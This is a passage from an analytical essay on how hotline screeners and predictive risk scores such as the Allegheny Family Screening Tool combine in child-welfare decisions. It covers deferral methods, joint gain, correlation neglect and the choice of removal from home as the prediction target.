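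The loss is smallest when the software hands over exactly those cases in which the expert is more likely than the software to be right, given the recorded facts. Training the classifier together with the function that chooses which cases to hand over lets the classifier fit the cases it will keep, since its errors on the others don't add to the loss.

Suppose half of all reports come from schools and half from relatives. The model is right on 85% of the school reports and 60% of the relatives' reports, while the screener is right on 75% of the school reports and 80% of the relatives' reports. Alone, the model is right 72.5% of the time and the screener 77.5%. If the model takes the school reports and the screener takes the relatives' reports, together they are right 82.5% of the time, which is better than either alone, and nobody has to judge whether to believe a score.

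*Too Much of the Same* (2026) defines coverage as the percentage of cases that the software decides without human help, and gives 90% as an example. The drawback for a hotline is clear, because at that setting screeners would never see nine out of ten reports. Allegheny's protocols look a little like deferral, but the county wrote them without asking where screeners do better than the model. An agency that wants a person to decide every report could still use the method to choose when to show the score.

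Deferral also needs data that hotlines rarely have. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes training cases that include both the right answer and the expert's own decision. Its analysis does not cover experts whose behaviour changes, and at a hotline that behaviour will change whenever the agency hires new staff or adopts a new policy. The paper also warns that accountability can be unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

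Passing on cases may also change the screeners who receive them. *Too Much of the Same* found that leading deferral methods tend to pass on an unbalanced selection of cases, and suggests that this could bias the experts' judgement. A screener who sees almost nothing but severe neglect might start to treat moderate neglect as normal. She would also have to judge the hardest reports without the model's help. Her time is limited too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the penalty for passing on a case as varying with the experts' workload, so a report that deserves a screener's attention on a quiet afternoon might not get it during a rush.

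### What Allegheny's screeners wanted

Kawakami and colleagues showed the Allegheny staff ten ideas for changing the tool they already used, seven of them as sketches. Not everyone saw every idea, and the researchers used three only to start a discussion. For five of the others, they report how many people thought the idea would be at least somewhat helpful.

| Idea | What the worker would see | Found it helpful |
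|---|---|---|
| Adjustable score | A new score after she adds or removes facts or people | 8 of 8 |
| Factors the worker may have missed | Facts behind the score that might explain why it differs from her view | 6 of 7 |
| Factors used and not used | What influenced the score, next to what the model could not take into account | 6 of 8 |
| Similar past cases | What happened in the most similar earlier cases | 6 of 9 |
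| Feedback | Her own past decisions and what followed | 4 of 6 |

The staff mostly wanted to know why the score differed from their own view. They have already formed an opinion by the time they run the tool, so one screener asked to see only the "independent factors, atypical to the normal" that had pushed the score up or down. They also wanted enough detail to judge whether a factor mattered, since it is hard to interpret "fourth referral" without knowing what the first three were about.

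They had less use for statistics about uncertainty, and several said that a curve of possible scores would not change their decisions. More of them liked the idea of a warning that a case was unusual, but only if it would, in the researchers' words, "complement (rather than duplicate)" what they could detect themselves. One supervisor saw no point in an alert that a report named no perpetrator, because anyone reading the report would see that. The same supervisor rejected comparisons with similar families, saying, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

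All eight people who saw the adjustable score liked it. They wanted to exclude relatives who had died or had no contact with the child, and a father's jail term from ten years ago. As a safeguard, they suggested showing supervisors both the original and adjusted scores, with a written reason for the change. Excluding such details is reasonable, but a screener who can remove whatever she considers irrelevant can also turn the score into a copy of her own opinion. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to allow such corrections while preventing this.

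The interviews show what a small group at one office thought they would find useful. The researchers built no working versions of these ideas, so they could not test whether any would improve decisions.

### Four objections to joint gain as a goal

Ferrario and colleagues think joint gain is valuable but object to making it the standard that a person and an AI system must meet together. Their first objection is that it lacks theoretical grounding. The usual explanation for joint gain is that people and software have different information and abilities. They argue that this is too general because it leaves out how a person compares two judgements and reaches a decision. In the example with 1,000 reports, it would explain the 260 disagreements but not why a screener would settle 180 of them correctly.

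Joint gain can also be calculated only after the right answers are known, and a screener who already had those answers would not need a score. Past gains may disappear when developers update the model, as Allegheny's developers have done twice, or when workers change their habits.

Critics also object that the definition measures only relative accuracy. If a screener alone is wrong 45% of the time and the score alone is wrong 44% of the time, a team that is wrong 40% of the time meets the definition. An overall gain can also hide worse decisions for one group of families, and it doesn't show whether the procedure is lawful or whether the model predicts the right thing.

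Finally, the definition leaves out the time and work needed to achieve the gain. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who uses speaker-recognition software to compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Her conclusions usually match the software's results, so combining the two adds little accuracy. But every extra round of checking takes time that she could spend on other cases, and she has to document it well enough to defend it in court.

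These objections would matter less if joint gain were common. But in a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, people with AI support often did better than people alone, yet on average they did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone.

### Joint gain as a sign of a reliable process

Their solution draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. They apply this to the whole procedure that a person and an AI system use to reach a prediction. A parent or a judge cannot check the prediction about a particular family, but can reasonably accept it if the procedure is reliable.

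Past joint gain is then one piece of evidence for reliability. Other evidence includes stable performance over time, similar error rates across groups, a suitable target for the prediction, trained staff, and someone who monitors the system and answers for its mistakes. Reliability does not require joint gain, because following a score that is never wrong would be perfectly reliable even though nobody could improve on it. Joint gain also does not guarantee reliability, since a team can achieve it and still be wrong 40% of the time.

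To account for cost, they subtract it from the gain:

net gain = min{*L*(worker), *L*(score)} − *L*(team) − *λ* × *c*

Here *c* measures the resources used in working together, and *λ* is the smallest improvement the agency demands per unit of *c*. In the earlier example, the team made 140 mistakes per 1,000 reports and the score alone made 180, a gain of 40. If each of the 260 disagreements takes 15 minutes to settle, *c* is 65 hours. If the agency wants at least one mistake avoided for every two hours of work, *λ* is 0.5 and the net gain is 40 − 32.5 = 7.5. If it wants at least one avoided for every hour, *λ* is 1 and there is a net loss of 25.

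This is a good answer to the objection about cost. An agency that uses the formula has to choose a value of *λ* and can publish its reasons, though the formula doesn't determine which value is right. Ferrario and colleagues suggest taking the value from existing internal rules, thresholds in fields such as health economics, or consultation with experts and the people affected.

They also largely answer the complaint about relative accuracy, since joint gain is no longer the only evidence. But they don't provide a way to combine the different kinds of evidence. One county might have a large joint gain and poor oversight, and another no gain and excellent oversight. Both could call their procedure reliable, and the proposal's only guidance is that the weight of each sign depends on the context.

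The reply about timing helps outsiders more than it helps the worker. A good track record gives a regulator some reason to accept the next decision, as long as the model and the staff haven't changed much. But a screener who sees a score of 18 on a report that seems trivial to her still can't tell whether the score is right this time.

The proposal explains why joint gain is worth measuring but not what produces it. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge this and advise researchers to look for the features that help in each field. A county choosing between a file summary, an aide like 7ei and a deferral rule gets little guidance from this.

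They do offer a checklist of what to report, including all three losses, results for different groups and the cost of working together. Allegheny already has much of the data it would need to calculate the losses, including the screeners' initial ratings, the scores and the final decisions. But it lacks the right answers to compare them with, especially for families that nobody visited. It could use placement in foster care instead, but the joint gain would then show only how well screeners and the score together predict placement.

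## How much of the score the worker already knows

Suppose a screener finds a report worrying and then sees a score of 18. If the score comes from records she has never opened, it gives her a second reason to worry. If it comes from the same three earlier referrals that worried her, it gives her no new reason, though she may think it does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically and shows how the same score can help one worker and mislead another.

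### The value of a signal, and the value it adds

Let *Y* be what the worker is trying to estimate, such as how much danger a child is in. *H* is what she knows about the case and *A* is the score. A loss function measures how far her estimate falls from *Y*. The value of a signal *S* is the largest reduction in average loss that anyone could get from it:

*v*(*S*) = lowest average loss without *S* − lowest average loss with *S*

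A worker who already has *H* needs to know the marginal value of the score, which is what it adds to *H*:

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

The accuracy a vendor advertises for a model reflects *v*(*A*). An agency that buys the most accurate model may therefore get one that adds less than a cheaper rival would, if the model's accuracy comes mainly from information screeners already read.

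Both definitions assume ideal use. To use a score ideally, the screener would have to know how reliable it is, how reliable she is herself, and how far the two rely on the same evidence. Nobody at a hotline knows all this. The main theorem therefore splits the actual effect of a score into two parts:

realised benefit = *v*(*A* | *H*) − penalty for misuse

The penalty is the average distance between the worker's estimate and the one an ideal user would make from the same information. If the penalty exceeds the score's marginal value, she would do better without the score.

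The theorem holds for Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error. It does not cover a decision whether to investigate that is scored only as right or wrong. One could still define a penalty for that decision as the shortfall from ideal use, but the penalty would no longer measure the distance between two estimates. For example, a screener's slightly high estimate does no damage unless it pushes a report over the threshold for investigation.

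### A worked example

The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher number is better. Suppose the general knowledge that a screener brings to any report has a precision of 1, what she learns about this case has a precision of 4, and the score also has a precision of 4. When loss is squared error and the evidence is normally distributed, the precisions of independent sources add up, and the expected loss is one divided by the total. The screener alone and the score alone each have an expected loss of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200.

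The overlap coefficient *λ* is the share of the score's facts that the worker already knows. Amin and colleagues imagine the evidence as many small, equally informative facts. The worker averages the ones she knows, and the score averages the ones it uses. If each uses 40 facts and they share 20, *λ* is 0.5.

Write *τ*₀, *τ*_H and *τ*_A for the precisions of the general knowledge, the worker and the score. For an ideal user, the score adds a precision of

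(1 − *λ*)² / (1/*τ*_A − *λ*²/*τ*_H)

This comes to 4 when *λ* is 0, to 1.33 when *λ* is 0.5 and to only 0.21 when *λ* is 0.9.

A worker with correlation neglect treats the score as if it were independent of what she knows. She adds the full 4 every time and thinks her total precision is *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*_H + *τ*_A = 9. Her expected loss is then

(*T* + 2*λτ*_A) / *T*²

| Overlap *λ* | Loss with ideal use | Loss with correlation neglect | Marginal value | Penalty |
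|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.010 |

At an overlap of 0.5, the score has lost more than half its marginal value, but the double-counting itself does little harm. The worker rightly gives her own evidence and the score equal weight, because they are equally precise. Her only mistake is to give too little weight to her general knowledge of what reports are usually like. At 0.9, the harm from double-counting cancels the score's marginal value, so she does no better with the score than without it.

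To find where help turns into harm, set her loss with the score equal to her loss alone, 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*_H), and solve for *λ*:

*λ* = *T* / (2(*τ*₀ + *τ*_H))

Here the threshold is 9/10 = 0.9. For a weak score with a precision of 1, *T* is 6 and the threshold drops to 0.6. It never drops below 0.5, so in this model a score that is mostly new to the worker helps her even if it is weak and she misjudges the overlap.

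Weak scores can also do more damage than exact copies. A score with a precision of 1 that uses only facts the screener already has raises her loss to 0.222, compared with 0.210 for a copy of everything she knows. The copy makes her count all 40 facts twice, which keeps their relative weights right, while the weak score makes her count ten facts twice and the other thirty once. Simple scores that reproduce most of a screener's decisions from a few familiar facts could therefore do this kind of damage.

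In the model, when *λ* is 0.5, the screener with the score does better than either alone until the score's precision reaches about 6.2. Above that, her double-counting does enough harm that the score does better alone. When *λ* is above 0.9, there is no such joint gain at any precision. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually do better than people using it. But in their model, a score stops improving once it has used all the facts available to it. If a county's records limited the score to a precision of 5, the screener with the score would remain the best choice when *λ* is 0.5.

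Even the ideal user in this model knows only how many of the score's facts are familiar, not which ones. If the screen listed the facts, she could set the 20 familiar ones aside and add the 20 new ones to her own 40. Her total precision would be 1 + 6 = 7, and her loss would fall from 0.158 to 0.143. This supports the Allegheny screener's request to see only the unusual factors behind a score.

### Rare events

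Evidence usually has diminishing returns. In the worked example, the score would reduce the loss by 0.800 for someone who knew nothing about the case, but by only 0.089 for the screener, even with no overlap. Amin and colleagues give a medical case in which the opposite happens.

Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the sick and falsely flag 1% of the healthy. Out of 100,000 patients, 100 are sick, and the doctor flags 70 of them along with 999 healthy people. A patient she flags has a 6.5% chance of being sick, and the same is true of a patient the AI system flags. If the two make their errors independently, both will flag 49 sick patients and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being sick. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag alone justifies it, but the two together identify about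 half the sick patients.

If the AI system repeats the doctor's flag, the chance that a flagged patient is ill stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the repeat for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83.1%, and will treat flagged patients even though more than nine in ten of them are healthy.

Child deaths and near-deaths are similarly rare, and they are the cases where a worried supervisor would most want a second flag. But the calculation holds only if the screener's errors and the score's errors are independent, even among families where nothing is wrong. An old referral from a malicious neighbour could both alarm the screener and raise the score.

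### Do people count shared evidence twice?

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested this in a laboratory. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers produced independent estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12, then the average of 12 with each of the other three estimates in turn (10.5, 11 and 6). This second group could work out the original estimates and arrive at 7.75, but anyone who averaged the four numbers shown would get 9.88.

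Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 in the second group, on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the repeated number and 1 means ignoring the problem. Raising the stakes barely changed the median (0.65). Most people either solved the problem or missed it completely.

The mistake went away under some conditions. The median fell to 0.00 when participants had only two messages to combine. Most also got the answer right when the experimenters showed them both the independent and the overlapping versions of the task, which drew attention to the shared source. Most participants evidently could do the arithmetic but did not see that they needed to. A screener has a harder job because she sees only the final score, whereas the participants knew exactly how the computers had produced each message.

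Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that participants gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. Correlation neglect alone cannot explain the underweighting, so they also propose overprecision, the tendency to think signals are more precise than they are.

The most relevant evidence about professionals comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had been trained on X-rays alone. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

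The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have beaten 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and fell when it gave an intermediate probability. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard.

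Agarwal and colleagues then compared several models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve. According to their analysis, giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, reduce its benefit but never make a radiologist's decisions worse. Ignoring the fact that both readings come from the same X-ray can make decisions worse, because it can push an estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a condition might affect 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has the condition, while the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. She should probably lower her estimate, but if she treats the AI's 30% as independent evidence, she will raise it, because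 30% is well above 10%.

Suppose the screener in the worked example makes both errors, treating the score as independent of what she knows but giving it only a quarter of its proper weight. With no overlap, her loss is 0.146 instead of 0.111 because she underuses information that is entirely new to her. At an overlap of 0.9, her loss is 0.196, slightly better than the 0.200 she would get by trusting the score fully. A habit of distrusting scores therefore increases her loss when the score is complementary but reduces it slightly when the score is redundant.

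Two randomised trials in child protection found that scores changed what workers did. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report that workers with access to a score shifted investigations towards children more likely to come to harm. In the trial described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, when supervisors in Northampton County saw the score alongside the standard case records, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care. The scores were evidently not redundant in practice, but a change in decisions cannot show whether a score added new facts or made people take familiar ones more seriously.

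### Measuring what a score adds

An agency can estimate how much a score adds to its workers' judgement from its own files, using a method from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. It needs past cases that record the worker's judgement before she saw the score, the score and the outcome. An analyst fits one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the worker's judgement alone and another that uses both the judgement and the score. She then works out the best decision for each case under each model and compares the results. The difference is the most that the score could have added. The analyst can also swap the two sources to find out how much the workers add to the score.

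Guo and colleagues applied the method to an existing study of fake videos and found that people left much of the useful information unused. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions captured only about 30%.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment with two AI models that were equally accurate but differed in how much they could add to people's own guesses. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them to make them hard to interpret. One model used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four undisguised features. Both had average errors of about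 14%, but the potential improvement from the first was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

Despite that large difference in potential, the first model reduced people's errors only slightly more than the second, by 6.2 percentage points against 6.0. The gap was much wider, 6.9 against 5.3, among participants whose screens highlighted the features that supplied information people tended to miss. If the groups with and without highlights were about equal in size, these averages imply that the second model helped slightly more when there were no highlights. People seem to need to see what is new in a score before they can benefit from it.

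Guo and colleagues' measure also accounts for a worker's inconsistency, which Amin and colleagues leave out. Removing inconsistency is the main benefit of a mirroring score, but the screener in the worked example always reads the same evidence in the same way, so a copy of her judgement adds nothing. Suppose instead that inconsistency cuts her precision from 4 to 2, while a copy of her policy keeps the full 4. The copy lowers her expected loss from 0.333 to 0.224, even if she wrongly treats it as independent. She knows every fact in the score, but the statistical overlap is only 0.5, because her own reading of those facts contains errors that the copy lacks.

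A score may improve on workers' decisions even when it uses only facts they already know. Comparing the score with their decisions would capture this improvement, which a comparison with the facts they know would miss. An agency should therefore not reject a score merely because its staff can already see all the inputs. It still needs to test the score against outcomes, and a hotline's records of outcomes are incomplete.

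### Language models that read case notes

Better technology does not necessarily reduce overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if each new model draws more facts at random from the same pool, the share of its facts that the worker already knows stays roughly constant. That share changes when the pool grows or workers start paying attention to different things.

Language models can add information from written notes to a risk score. For a hotline, how much of that information is new to the screener depends on which notes the model uses. Ten years of other caseworkers' entries will mostly contain things she doesn't know, while her own summary of the call will mostly repeat what she has just heard.

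Developers can also train a language model to find information that a recommendation may have overlooked. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) start with an existing recommendation and a related text, such as a radiology report. A language model first lists the findings that occur in a large set of such texts, such as an enlarged heart, and marks which texts contain each one. A regression then estimates how the findings and the recommendation together relate to the outcome. For each past case, the researchers pick the smallest set of findings that would have improved the decision most, given the recommendation. They train the model to produce those findings, then refine it with a reward that depends on how much its findings improve on the recommendation. The model gets no reward for a finding that is absent from the text.

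They tested the result with 232 people who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on the views of one demographic group, and the correct answer was the majority view of a much broader group. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% of the time when the model also showed them what was missing from the recommendation. With a direct prediction from a stronger model, which in theory carried the most information, they were right 48.2% of the time.

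These participants could already see the whole text, so the overlap would be 100% if measured by the facts available to them. They still gained 11 percentage points, apparently because they had not known which parts of the text mattered. An Allegheny screener with an open file and no time to read it is in a similar position. However, she has far more experience with her task than they had with theirs, and Guo and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well may gain less.

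At a hotline, the screener's initial rating could serve as the recommendation and the family's file as the text. Instead of a score of 17, she might see that two notes from last year mention a man the report does not name. She could check this in the file, and she would know whether she had already considered it.

The method has weaknesses that would matter in child protection. It discards findings that appear too rarely in the training texts, and a rare detail can be the decisive one. It also depends on the first language model extracting the right details. When two doctors reviewed its output on heart patients, one saw that it had missed a patient's history of heart problems, and the other thought that in one case its findings merely agreed with the original prediction. As screeners learn from the findings, they will also start to notice such details themselves, so the developers would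 have to keep re-estimating what is still new to the screeners.

Notes also leave things out. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, found that only 52% of 584 published medical case reports contained enough information to place the patient in a risk category. In tests with incomplete notes, a system that treated every undocumented finding as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. A better system used a language model to mark each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated the highest and lowest scores the patient could have, and the system asked a question only if the answer could change the category. It was 99.4% accurate, the same as a system that asked about everything, with about half as many questions. A hotline could use the same approach while the caller is still on the phone, since the screener can often find out in a few seconds what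 the file doesn't record.

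## Whether the score and the decision aim at the same thing

A screener can know every fact behind a score, accept that the score is accurate, and still be right to decide against it, because the score and the decision aim at different things. The Allegheny score and the score in the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills both estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, while the screener has to decide whether today's allegation warrants an investigation.

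A score that predicts removal perfectly can still differ from a screener who always knows which reports warrant a visit. If 300 of 1,000 reports warrant a visit, 100 will end in removal, and 80 belong to both groups, the score and the screener will differ on 240 reports. In 220 of these, the family needs a visit but will never lose a child. The other 20 will end in removal, but nothing is wrong yet. Neither the score nor the screener is mistaken, and more information would not improve either one. But an agency that judged the screener by removals would count all 240 as her errors.

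*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the tool's developers, uses the perfect score in what it calls the oracle test. If an oracle told you with certainty which children would enter foster care, any worries you still had about the tool would not be about accuracy. The county's figures show how much the screening decision differs from a prediction of removal. Before the tool was introduced, 13% of the children whose reports screeners sent to investigation entered care within two years. If removal were the purpose of investigating, almost nine in ten of those investigations would have been mistakes.

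### Why the developers chose removal

Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for predicting a child's removal from home. First, removal is directly observable, and they considered it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Second, screeners don't decide on removals. If the model had predicted something screeners do decide, a high score might have led them to bring about the predicted outcome, and later versions of the model would have been trained on that outcome. Allegheny County DHS (2024), a review of research by the county's human services department, stresses that a judge has to order the removal and that investigators never see the score.

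Reviews of cases that ended in a critical incident provide a separate justification for the two-year horizon. They had found families with several reports, each screened out for defensible reasons, but the families' full histories showed that the agency should have stepped in.

Predicting repeat reports, the main alternative, had other problems besides custody disputes. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania required more people to report suspected abuse, so reporting patterns changed just after the period the training data covered. Vaithianathan and colleagues add that racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage, and a model that predicts future reports would reproduce it.

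### Predicting the agency's own behaviour

Removal is still an action by the child protection system. Vaithianathan and colleagues concede "valid concerns" that their model predicts the system's response to a family instead of the danger to the child. The judge's role doesn't fully answer this, because judges rule on the cases the agency brings. Once a family has an open case, professionals may notice and report things that would go unseen in a family without one. Each new report can then raise the family's score the next time someone calls, because the model gives weight to past referrals. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, also points out that the tool influences which children the county removes, and therefore the outcome by which people judge its accuracy. The audit doesn't estimate how strong this feedback is.

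Agency practice can also change for reasons unrelated to danger, and a model fitted to older records then predicts how the agency used to respond. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) found that, among investigated children, the probability that the county opened a case fell after the tool was introduced, by 20% for discretionary reports and by 18% for reports that the law requires the county to investigate. The tool plays no part in the legally required investigations, so the county attributes the drop mostly to other changes in policy and practice. Removals after discretionary reports also fell.

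Much of the evidence for such models' accuracy has the same weakness, because it relies on outcomes that depend on someone reporting the family or on the agency's own decisions. For example, the county's 2024 review cites a Californian comparison of a statistical model with Structured Decision Making, a widely used checklist. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated riskiest, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen by the checklist. The model's group also had more repeat reports and more substantiated allegations.

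The developers therefore looked outside the agency for a measure of harm. They linked the county's reports to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most local children use. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report with the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 means the odds are equal.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
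|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score tracks more than the agency's own decisions, but its link to abusive injuries is weak. If 2% of the lower-risk children came to hospital with such an injury, a ratio of 1.46 would mean that about 2.9% of the high-risk children did.

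Cancer was a control, because a score for maltreatment should not predict it. The developers saw no strong link and concluded that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. But for non-Black children, the ratio is higher for cancer than for abusive injury, and the 95% interval for cancer (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. Childhood cancer is rare, so this may be chance. It could also mean that a high score partly identifies families whose children are in worse health generally.

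The link between score and injury is weaker for Black children. One possible reason is that the system removes Black children at lower levels of danger, which makes removal a weaker sign of danger for them. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that racial differences in reporting and investigation may make a proxy more accurate for some groups than for others. When they tested a copy of version 1 on investigated reports, half of the Black children who scored 20 entered care, compared with 30% of the White children. A score of 20 therefore understated Black children's risk of removal relative to White children's. Removal records cannot show whether it also understated the danger they were in. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the proxy problem arguably worse in criminal justice, where scores meant to predict re-offending actually predict re-arrest.

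### What screeners thought the score was for

The researchers who showed Allegheny's staff ideas for redesigning the tool also studied how the staff worked with the existing one. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes two visits to the hotline office, about 37.5 hours in all. The researchers observed nine screeners and two supervisors and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions. The screeners took 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and the supervisors made 14 decisions. The researchers then interviewed all eleven people and two more supervisors.

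Some of the recorded disagreements arose because the model lacked information. In one case, the caller described worrying details about a relative visiting a child. The tool had no record of the visit and gave a low score, but the staff screened the report in. In another, the score seemed high mainly because of the child's father, whom the screener knew to be in jail and out of contact with the child. The model also receives only the type of allegation, such as "Parent/Child Conflict", which can cover anything from an ordinary argument to a dangerous one. Better data could in principle resolve disagreements like these.

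Better data would not settle all of these disagreements. A supervisor complained about high scores on reports of truancy, which "doesn't put a 15 or 16-year-old kid at high risk". A teenager's record may be accurate, and he may well enter care within two years, but the supervisor meant that missing school does not put him in danger now.

Several screeners made this objection more generally. One said the risk of removal within two years sometimes did not feel "super relevant" to the decision. Another thought the agency's involvement would itself raise that risk, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". The same screener had heard that the tool would find families who slip through the cracks, but the families it kept sending to investigation seemed to be "tripping on every single crack".

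The county's managers saw this as a problem of trust. In 2018 a deputy director said that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation" and that getting them to trust the score was a process. Kawakami and colleagues think that distrust explains only part of the problem. Some staff believed that long-term risk should not affect a screening decision, while others were willing to consider it but did not know how. When the allegation is trivial but the score is 17, the screener has to decide whether to send an investigator today because of what might happen next year.

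The study covers 13 people in one office. But caseworkers in Wildeman's study similarly complained about how heavily their tool weighted history, and the developers' data suggest a wider gap between the score and screeners' judgement. Screeners initially rate risk as low, moderate or high, and safety as no threat, impending danger or present danger. In 11,157 reports from the tool's early period, Chouldechova and colleagues found no clear association between these ratings and the score. Different targets could explain this, but so could different information or inaccuracy in either the ratings or the score. Since even the risk rating showed no clear association, the difference between immediate and later danger probably doesn't fully explain the result.

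An agency could learn more by asking screeners, for a few weeks, to estimate the chance of removal alongside each decision. If a screener's estimate matches a high score and she still screens the report out, she is basing her decision on something other than the chance of removal. If her estimate is far from the score, she is using different evidence or interpreting it differently. Kawakami and colleagues warn that without such a check, comparisons of accuracy may measure workers on a task they are not performing.

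The county's 2024 review discusses this study's findings about poor training and pressure to follow the score, but not the complaint about the target. It does suggest showing screeners several scores for different outcomes, which would at least make clear what each one predicts.

### Policy choices inside the model

The ACLU's auditors argue that other design choices also settle policy questions. They had the county's records for 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a slightly updated version 2 that was in use in 2021. They objected to three values they saw in the design: treating families as risky by association, preferring more data to less, and marking people permanently.

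The first objection is to showing screeners only the highest score in a household. In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The allegation concerns the 5-year-old, whose score is low, but the screener sees "high-risk protocol". In the developers' test data, this protocol would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk, and the number of children did not explain the gap.

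The audit acknowledges a partial defence for the county, whose policy of assessing every child on a report is older than the tool. This policy justifies scoring all three children, but it doesn't explain why the screener should see only one score. It also doesn't justify measuring the model's accuracy child by child when the tool labels whole households.

To test the preference for more data, the auditors rebuilt the model without juvenile probation records. Its chance of ranking a removed child above a child who stayed at home fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The share of families with such a record who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. The auditors got the same 0.737 when they dropped permanent marks, such as whether a parent had ever been in the county jail. The jail marker applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others.

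These results are good evidence that including the records was a choice, not a technical necessity. They are weaker evidence that the records are useless, because an average over all children can hide a larger loss for a small group. They also concern only the prediction of removal, and a record that adds little to that prediction could still help predict harm, or the reverse.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The county's 2024 review doesn't mention the audit but defends the tool in general terms. It argues that checklists, the usual alternative, rely on subjective ratings and that agencies have rarely tested them locally. It also cites studies in which racial gaps narrowed after counties introduced predictive tools. The county and the developers have also suggested that the tool can weed out meritless reports, according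 to a news article published by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, but a report can have merit even when the chance of removal is low.

### The riskiest family and the family a visit helps most

Even if a score measured danger perfectly, an agency with one free investigator and two waiting reports could not tell from the scores alone which visit would do more good.

Family A has a long history with the county. The county closed the family's last case in spring, after the parents had completed every programme it could offer. Family B has no history with the county. A neighbour says that the mother is alone with a newborn and seems depressed, and that the heating has been off for a week. An investigator could get the heating repaired and arrange for a nurse to visit.

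| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 19 | 8 |
| Chance of removal if investigated | 30% | 4% |
| Chance of serious harm without a visit | 40% | 15% |
| Chance of serious harm with a visit | 37% | 5% |
| Children spared harm per 100 such visits | 3 | 10 |

Family A is at greater risk on every measure, but if harm would be equally serious in both homes, a visit to family B prevents more than three times as much harm. If the harm in family A would be more than about 3.3 times as bad, the investigator should go there first, so the agency also has to decide how to weigh severity.

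A forecast of removal within two years, the Allegheny target, doesn't show whether today's visit would make the difference or whether the child would be removed after the next report anyway. A defender of the target might reply that removal is one way an investigation protects a child, so a high chance of removal shows that a visit would lead to action. That is true of some children, but the argument assumes that removal leaves the child better off.

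Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that standard prediction methods don't show what would happen under a different decision. To estimate the benefit of a visit, researchers need to compare similar families who did and did not receive one, but screeners choose whom to visit partly for reasons that aren't recorded in any database. Bail studies have a related problem, because they lack outcomes for people whom judges kept in jail. They can sometimes solve it by treating the assignment of cases to judges as random. The developers doubt that this would work in Allegheny, where screeners and supervisors sit together and influence one another's decisions.

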